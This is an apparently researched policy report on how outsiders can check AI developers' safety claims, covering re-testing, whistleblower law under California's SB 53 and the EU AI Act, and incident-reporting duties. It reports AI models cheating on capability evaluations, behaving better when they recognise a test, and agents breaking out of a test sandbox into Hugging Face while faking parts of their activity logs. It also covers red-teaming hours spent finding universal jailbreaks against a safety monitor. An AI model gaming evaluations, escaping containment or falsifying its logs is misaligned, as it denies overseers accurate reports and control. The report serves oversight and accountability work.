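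A model can make a re-test inconclusive by cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, but the model attempted to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. If evaluators can't agree which successes to count, they can't tell whether a developer has overstated the number.

### Claims that customers can't test

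Most of these disputes concerned capability claims, about how well a model performs a task. Outsiders can often repeat such a test on the released model. Safety claims, such as a statement that a filter catches dangerous requests or that a model does not work against its developer, may require unreleased versions, internal logs or a model with its safeguards switched off. Claims about dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty, because a model with safeguards may refuse to do the test. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains claims of several kinds:

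| What OpenAI reported | What outsiders would need to check it |
|---|---|
| The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web software | An account that the safeguards do not block, and a list of the 34 challenges that OpenAI ran out of 40 |
| The model passed 80% of simulated network attacks | OpenAI's internal scenarios, and a version that will attempt them |
| A monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts in a deliberately difficult set | The prompts, the experts' labels and the monitor's decisions |
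| Monitoring of staff's use suggested that the model rarely works against its developer's intentions | Logs from inside the company |

Ordinary accounts are a poor way to test safeguards like these. OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model, counts each account's violations and can suspend users. Researchers who sent 200 requests for help with hacking might get some answers from the weaker model, or lose the account before they finished. They would learn something useful about how well the whole system protects the public, but they couldn't check a claim about the model alone.

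Refusals can also distort measurements of what a model knows. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level, it counts those responses as successes so that it doesn't underestimate the model. Outsiders who counted them as failures would get a score 30 percentage points lower from the same answers.

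A strong safety claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. A single request that gets through shows that a safeguard does not block everything, but a team that finds no way through may not have tried for long enough. Testers with access from OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, techniques that would defeat the monitor on all six sample requests. They found six such jailbreaks, or about one for every 229 hours of work, though the more skilled groups were faster. An outside team that tested for only a week could easily find none and wrongly conclude that the monitor was secure.

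### Developers testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial solution in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings in August. The companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards for the tests, which gave the testers access that ordinary customers lack.

The results showed weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI tested how often Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made up facts, and found that they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to cooperate with simulated users who wanted help with serious harm.

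A rival developer has the skill and computing power to run difficult tests. It also has a commercial reason to look for faults, unlike an auditor who hopes for another contract. But the two companies tested general behavior and did not check the accuracy of figures in each other's safety reports or search each other's internal logs. Participation was voluntary, and companies that expect to be tested in return have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the pairs of companies and the tests, though developers would still be reluctant to show a competitor an unreleased model.

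Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it, so a good result in any re-test is weaker evidence than a bad one. A developer and an outsider can also get the same figure and both be wrong. Re-testers can make their requests look more like ordinary work, but they can't be sure that a model treats the requests as coming from customers.

### Checking claims by reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

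Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept its published promises, which requires no access to the model. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards that its own safety framework required for such a model. If that is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. OpenAI denied the allegation, and a spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

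The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with High cybersecurity capability. These include safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The column sets no further condition. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI says that such a model could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

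The Midas Project took the requirement as written, which meant that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to trigger it. OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in tests. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

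The Midas Project's reading fits the list of requirements better. If OpenAI had wanted to limit the safeguards to autonomous models, that column was the obvious place to say so. But the phrase about autonomy had been in the framework since April 2025, ten months before the dispute, so OpenAI did not invent it to excuse this release. The mismatch could be the result of careless drafting rather than an intention to deceive.

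Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about the model's long-range autonomy was uncertain. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of work in a computer terminal. But it also wrote in the system card that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The security firm Irregular, however, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, and that in other challenges it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, especially since a less advanced predecessor had already led rankings for completing long tasks.

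OpenAI monitored how staff used the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes for internal deployment risks. If the Midas Project's reading was correct, OpenAI would therefore have struggled to show that it met the requirement.

A small watchdog with no special access raised a serious legal question within a week, at almost no cost. But the watchdog depended heavily on OpenAI's candor, because the company had published the framework, the High rating, the limits of its monitoring and the note about the wording. A developer that wanted to deceive could have rated the model lower or claimed that the safeguards were in place, and readers would have had nothing to check those claims against.

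California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and no public ruling appears to have followed. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Those were later models, so their autonomy does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

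In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The next month, the Midas Project again used published documents to make an allegation, claiming that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, but the California Department of Justice described that case in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) as one about cybersecurity incidents, and no court has decided it yet.

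## Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 and EU law

The Midas Project could question OpenAI's compliance because OpenAI had published documents that seemed to conflict. If a developer publishes a false figure and nothing that contradicts it, its own staff and contractors are the most likely to notice. California and the European Union now protect some of them against dismissal and other retaliation for reporting a concern. California protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken, but leaves out contractors. EU law protects contractors, but only when they report a breach of EU law.

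### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Refusing risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, described such agreements to a US Senate hearing in September. The San Francisco Public Press quotes him as saying that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that people who signed could not tell anybody about the agreement.

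In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

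SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers and violations to the authorities. OpenAI could not use an agreement like the 2024 one to keep a safety engineer from reporting them to the Attorney General. But SB 53 does not protect statements to the press, so it would not stop a company from asking staff to promise never to criticize it in public. The act also refers only to employees, and a court might have to decide whether that includes former employees.

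The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity. Taking back $2 million in equity from an employee for calling the Attorney General would probably still count as retaliation, but doing so over a newspaper interview might not.

### How the two laws compare

California protects AI whistleblowers through two laws. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report a breach of the law. SB 53 gives extra rights to "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required every member state to pass its own protections. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these protections to people who report breaches of the act. In their guide to the directive for people working in AI, Koivula and Koch explain how the directive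 and the act fit together.

| Question | California, any employee | California, covered employees | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees, but not contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers |
| What may they report? | A breach of law, including SB 53 | Also a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws |
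| To whom? | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | For a catastrophic risk: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in some circumstances |
| How sure must they be? | Reasonable cause to believe it | The same, though good faith is enough to use the internal channel | Reasonable grounds to believe it was true when they reported it |
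| What if the employer retaliates? | Damages, court orders and a fine of up to $10,000 | The same | Reinstatement and full back pay, with further damages in some countries |

### False statements and lawful dangers

An employee in any job at a frontier developer can report a breach of SB 53. Breaches include making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, failing to follow its own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI says employees can now, for the first time, correct their company's published statements about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

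SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Employees do not have to determine whether this exception applies before they report. An engineer who has seen test logs from one model version and a published figure for another would probably have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. If investigators later found an honest mistake, the company might avoid a fine, and the engineer would still have protection.

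Covered employees may also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. The 2024 letter described this gap, but SB 53 fills it only for very large dangers. If a safety engineer believes that a model is about to help somebody fatally poison 30 people, and the company has broken no rule, a report to the Attorney General would have no protection because 30 deaths is below the threshold of more than 50. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 also requires the deaths to come from a single incident. A model that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths over a year might not qualify. The institute says that existing law in New York covers significant harm to even one person.

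Employees may also struggle to tell whether they are covered. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to loss of property. The law could therefore be read broadly to cover everyone who works on information security, because they are responsible for the risk of such an incident, or narrowly to cover only the team that studies catastrophic risks. The courts may have to settle this, and until they do, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has to guess whether they are covered.

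SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply to foundation models, a broad category of general-purpose models, while most of the company's duties under the act concern only frontier models. A covered employee at a frontier developer may therefore warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model that falls just below the 10^26 threshold. Kaplan's statement about the Claude models released in 2026 suggests that this could matter in practice. The same employee might have no protection for reporting a false figure about that model, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to frontier models.

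### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report these dangers and violations internally and anonymously. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

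This channel could help expose deception as well as correct errors. Suppose a covered employee reports in January that the 99% safeguard figure came from a version that customers cannot use. The directors must learn of the report by the end of March. If the company repeats the figure in April, it can hardly claim to be acting in good faith, because dated records show what its leaders knew.

The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, objects to the quarterly briefings for the same reason. Lawyers in all kinds of corporate lawsuits could use them to argue that directors knew of a problem and ignored it. The post predicts that companies would produce defensive paperwork instead of improving safety. It proposes sending reports to an audit committee and keeping the summaries out of most lawsuits while letting regulators see them. This would preserve the evidence an overseer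 needs. The final act has no such protection, so legal departments worried about lawsuits have a reason to keep written responses short and vague.

The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can often work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially if few people may use the channel, and that SB 53 does not forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel on a good-faith suspicion, but can bring a retaliation claim under SB 53 only if they had reasonable cause for that suspicion. An employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under the act. The institute adds that a channel run by the company's own lawyers might deter employees from reporting, since those lawyers' duty is to the company.

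### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 first has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard is demanding, so a company that dismissed an engineer three weeks after a report would need something like a list of planned job cuts that predated the report and included the engineer's name. Without a rule like this, the employee would have to prove what managers were thinking, using documents that the company holds.

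Courts can also act before a trial. A judge must grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. *More on SB 53* calls this a "layoff shield" and warns that an employee who expects to lose their job could file a weak claim and block the dismissal for months. This is a real risk because the standard for a temporary order is low, but the order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to the claim. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's general law already offered similar orders to employees who report violations. SB 53 mainly extends this remedy to people who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

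California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, while a false statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The Commissioner's fine is too small to deter such a company, so deterrence has to come from lawsuits by employees. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, as whistleblower laws usually do, and that it allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an employee could win damages under the existing Labor Code. Even so, the employee may have to pay for a long lawsuit to establish this, though a court may make the company pay the legal fees of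 an employee who wins.

These cases can be hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's extra rights would probably not apply, because concerns about children using a product fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could apply if she had reasonable cause to think the launch would break a law.

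### The EU's reporting tool and directive

At the end of November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool. People with a professional connection to a model developer can send documents in any official EU language without giving their names, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office promises to:

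- confirm receipt within seven working days
- tell the person within 14 working days whether it can handle the case
- report back on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances

SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law also does not require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or keep the sender's identity confidential. At the AI Office, three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. It praised the rules, but it had helped draft the channel's policies and acknowledged that it could not check how well the protections work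 in practice.

For the reporting tool's first eight months, its users depended on secrecy for protection, because the Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026. Before then, a developer that identified an informant could have retaliated without breaking the directive, unless the report also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

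The directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors, suppliers, shareholders and former workers, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. SB 53's provisions do not cover relatives. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a strong deterrent to reporting in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. California's general law, however, forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member reported a breach of law. People in the EU can report to their employer, to the authorities, or to both at once. Organizations with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. If the employer then harms the person who reported, it has to prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report.

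The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if they first reported the breach and the company or authority failed to deal with it properly within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities are colluding with the company.

The European rules also have gaps. A report has to concern a breach of EU law, so an insider who sees a new danger that no rule addresses may have less protection than a covered employee in California. This gap may be small, because attempts to evade the purpose of a rule count as breaches and the AI Act's duties on the most capable models are broad. A more worrying problem is internal deployment, which outsiders can hardly observe. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, while SB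 53 covers them explicitly.

Protection also varies by country because each member state wrote its own law to implement the directive. All had adopted one by July 2025, but the Commission had found weaknesses in several, including in what people could report and how well they were protected from retaliation. In Belgium, a public institute offers whistleblowers legal help and money for court costs. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI. Some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports, and many countries have tightened the conditions for going public. Countries may also be slow to add the AI Act to the rules their whistleblower laws cover.

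### Did the Digital Omnibus change any of this?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents the changes mainly as relief for companies after delays to technical standards, but the amendments kept the act's whistleblower protection. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, still includes the article that applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches.

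The Omnibus did change which breaches can be reported. It postponed the duties on many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so nobody can report a breach of those duties until they apply. This matters less for frontier developers, because the act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Orrick adds that the Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. Since the reporting tool covers AI systems within the office's remit as well as general-purpose models, it may now be the right channel for more reports.

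### One tester under both laws

Suppose a developer hires a tester for six months as an independent contractor. While checking old logs, she sees that the published 99% safeguard figure came from an earlier version of the model, and that the version on sale does worse. Her manager tells her to leave the report alone, and her contract has a confidentiality clause.

If she works in California, neither SB 53 nor the general law protects her, even though the state would want her information. The figure may be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the manager's reply suggests that the company knows it. The developer could end her contract the day after she reports it, and SB 53's ban on contracts that silence people applies only to covered employees. She could argue in court that she was really an employee, which might work if she had worked full-time for the company for years but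 is less likely to work after six months.

The tester's safest option might be to tell an employee. An engineer on the release team who looked at the same logs would have reasonable cause to report a violation, and California law would protect the engineer. But the information could reach the Attorney General this way only if the engineer was willing to take the risk of reporting it.

An employee of an outside evaluation company would be in a similar position. The general law might stop the company from dismissing the employee for reporting a violation, but SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending its contract with the company. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that lawmakers cut protection for evaluators from the bill at the last minute. They warn that a non-disclosure agreement can forbid an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the developer's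 own board, about a serious risk.

If the tester worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, the directive would treat her as a potential whistleblower. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and revealed a breach of the AI Act. The breach would be fairly clear if the developer had given the AI Office the 99% figure in answer to a formal request, because a misleading answer can bring a fine. If the figure had appeared only on the company's website, she would have to explain how it concealed a failure to assess or limit serious risks. She could hand over the logs if doing so was necessary to expose the breach and served the public interest, but this would not justify copying the model.

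If she filed her report on September 1, 2026, the AI Office should confirm receipt by September 10 and tell her by September 21 whether it could take the case. Feedback would be due by December 1, or by March 1, 2027 in exceptional circumstances. The developer might have replaced the model by then, but the AI Office could investigate even if the old one was no longer on sale. It could ask for the test records and compare their version numbers with those in the release records. If that was not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using access through an API and even to the source code.

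If the developer ended her contract after the report, it would have to prove in an Irish court that it had another reason. A tester in California could send the same evidence through the same EU tool with the same confidentiality, but EU law would not protect her from retaliation. AIWI suggests that some American insiders may get protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their evidence shows that the company misled its shareholders. They would have to follow a separate procedure, and a false safeguard figure might not matter enough to investors to qualify.

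### Should California protect more people?

California nearly protected the tester. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that protected both employees and contractors of large developers. Between September 2 and September 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments removed contractors and left only covered employees with the right to report catastrophic risks. The San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for the changes. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told its reporter that he could not recall the details.

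Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defends the narrower scope. He says AI companies were worried about public accusations and exposure of their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would lead more people to abuse the law. The sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking those worries into account. Contractors may also work for several competing developers, which gives companies another reason to worry about the information they take with them.

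SB 53 protects reports to the authorities, not to newspapers or competitors, which weakens the trade-secret argument. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports to other parts of government. Letting contractors report on the same terms would add some risk of leaks, since more people could hand over documents. California could reduce that risk by adopting the EU's condition that disclosing a trade secret be necessary to expose the breach.

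False alarms are a more serious concern, and the burden they create depends on their number. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 1,000 employees and 2,000 contractors, and 1% of each group would send a report each year if protected. Suppose also that 3 of the employees' 10 reports and 2 of the contractors' 20 would prove correct. Protecting contractors as well as employees would then raise the number of correct reports from 3 to 5, but reduce the share that are correct from 30% to 17%. If each report took 40 hours to check, the contractors' reports would take 800 hours, less than half of one investigator's working year. But if 10% of contractors sent reports and still only 2 proved correct, the state would need more than four investigators to check all 200. Neither side has published real figures.

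Experience in other fields gives some reason to expect the smaller burden. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and found that those federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. Dyck and colleagues found that even rewards of tens of millions of dollars did not bring a higher share of weak lawsuits in American health care. Still, a mistaken claim about an AI model's hidden abilities may be much harder for an official to dismiss than a mistaken report of a brake fault, which a railroad inspector can check against a known standard.

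Some criticism of SB 53 overstates its limits. The act protects a covered employee who reports a danger before it causes harm, and any employee can report a false statement that has hurt nobody, yet the San Francisco Public Press says the act does not protect reports made before harm occurs. SB 53 also explicitly preserves the general law for employees outside narrow safety roles, although the newspaper presents protection as available only to staff in those roles. Whistleblowers need reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, which is easier than showing that it is, as Luskin writes they would have to do. An employee without a lawyer may not know the difference, though.

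The critics have a stronger case against the exclusion of contractors and the threshold of 50 deaths. Neither limit does much to protect trade secrets. A threshold may discourage trivial reports, but this one would also exclude reports of a danger to 40 people. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals were still before Congress in August.

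### Can the authorities judge a technical tip?

A protected report exposes a deception only if somebody at the receiving office understands it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asked employees of frontier developers how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Every respondent answered "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All", according to Ganz and Koch. They do not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the organization that ran the survey. The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried. But even a few insiders with such doubts are cause for concern, because people rarely risk their careers on a report they think is useless.

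How much expertise an official needs depends on the tip. To check the contracted tester's claim, an investigator could compare the version number in the test log with the one in the release record. This requires access to documents but little knowledge of AI. If an employee reported that a model hides its abilities during tests, the office would need a way to run new tests on the model and specialists to design them.

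The AI Office is better equipped for that second kind of report. It can demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to serious risks. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power to test a model. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. One expert could sort plausible tips from confused ones, but could hardly re-run a developer's safety tests alone.

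California's most unusual protection lets covered employees tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but such a report may not result in any action. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. The Attorney General may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the institute could not identify a federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. A report of a false statement is more useful because the Attorney General can sue the developer over the statement.

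### Reports received so far

The public cannot yet tell how often AI insiders use these protections. The European Commission's page about its tool doesn't give the number of reports. California's Attorney General must publish anonymized, combined information every year from January 1, 2027. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies had behaved well or that employees did not trust the channel. Figures on how many reports led to investigations, and how long those investigations took, would be more useful, but SB 53 does not specifically require them.

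California's annual count may also omit some of the most useful reports, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish information only about reports from covered employees. If an engineer outside that group reported that a published safeguard figure was false, the general law would protect the engineer, but the count would not have to include the report.

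## Duties to report AI incidents

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will from January 1, 2027. But California defines an incident so narrowly that a developer may not have to tell the state if its AI agents break into another company's servers.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
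|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | New York State | 72 hours |
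| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The same authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer does not have to send the 24-hour warning to Cal OES, the office that collects incident reports, so Cal OES may learn of the most urgent incidents up to two weeks after the police do. A report to Cal OES needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to include logs or name the model version. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to.

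New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has also passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main elements of all three states' acts. A California official told legislators in August that the New York and Illinois acts were very similar to SB 53. If they define incidents as narrowly as SB 53 does, New York's shorter deadline will not make developers report the events that California's law leaves out.

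The EU's duty covers more models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Many of the Claude models that Kaplan described as below 10^26 could therefore fall under the European duty. The code of practice sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

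- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but can more easily dispute what counts as undue delay.

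The Digital Omnibus left these duties on general-purpose models in place, but it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems will in effect not start until those dates.

### SB 53's four kinds of incident

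A frontier developer in California must report an event if:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

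Theft of weights or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. But for a catastrophic risk, the harm must exceed the act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. It is not fully clear whether an attack that could have killed thousands but killed ten would qualify, since the risk arguably materialized even though the harm stayed below the threshold.

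The following invented cases show how the Californian and European rules differ.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's servers, injure nobody and do little damage | No, unless they also deceived their developer in a way that shows much higher catastrophic risk | Probably, within 5 days |
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
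| A customer follows a model's instructions and poisons two people, who die | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days |
| An agent nearly shuts down a water plant, but an engineer stops it | No, unless deception was involved | Not by itself |
| A model secretly disables its monitor during routine internal work, harming nobody | Yes, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not by itself |

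Of California's four kinds of reportable incident, deception by a model is the only one that requires no harm. It is also the only one with an exception for tests, which covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so deception during that test could still count. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported instead that the act excludes that kind of safety evaluation.

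Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold. An August 10 legislative hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), centered on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentioned death, injury and financial damage but not deception. Yet the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state could still be right, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the absence of injuries does not settle whether it did.

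A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Requiring reports of every failed containment test could give a small office more reports than it can investigate. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, so administrative convenience may not fully explain its limits. State Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said this.

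California is considering a wider definition of a reportable incident. On September 18, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) called for recommendations on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported. In November, the Governor published recommendations that included broader incident reporting, but the legislature has not acted on them. OpenAI also wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards," according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

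### The company reports on itself

A developer that wants to hide an incident is usually the one required to report it. It decides how closely to search its logs, whether an event meets the legal definition and whether to submit the report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

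Developers can most easily hide incidents that harm nobody outside the company. If an agent attacks another business, the victim may detect it, as Hugging Face did. But if a model disables a monitor on the developer's own network, the only evidence may be the developer's logs and what a few engineers remember. California's rule on model deception therefore covers the incidents that outsiders are least able to discover.

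A company can also fail to report an incident because it never noticed it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems. A mistake in the test setup had connected the models to the internet. An Anthropic manager told the hearing that the models had believed they were still in a test and that the company had notified the organizations.

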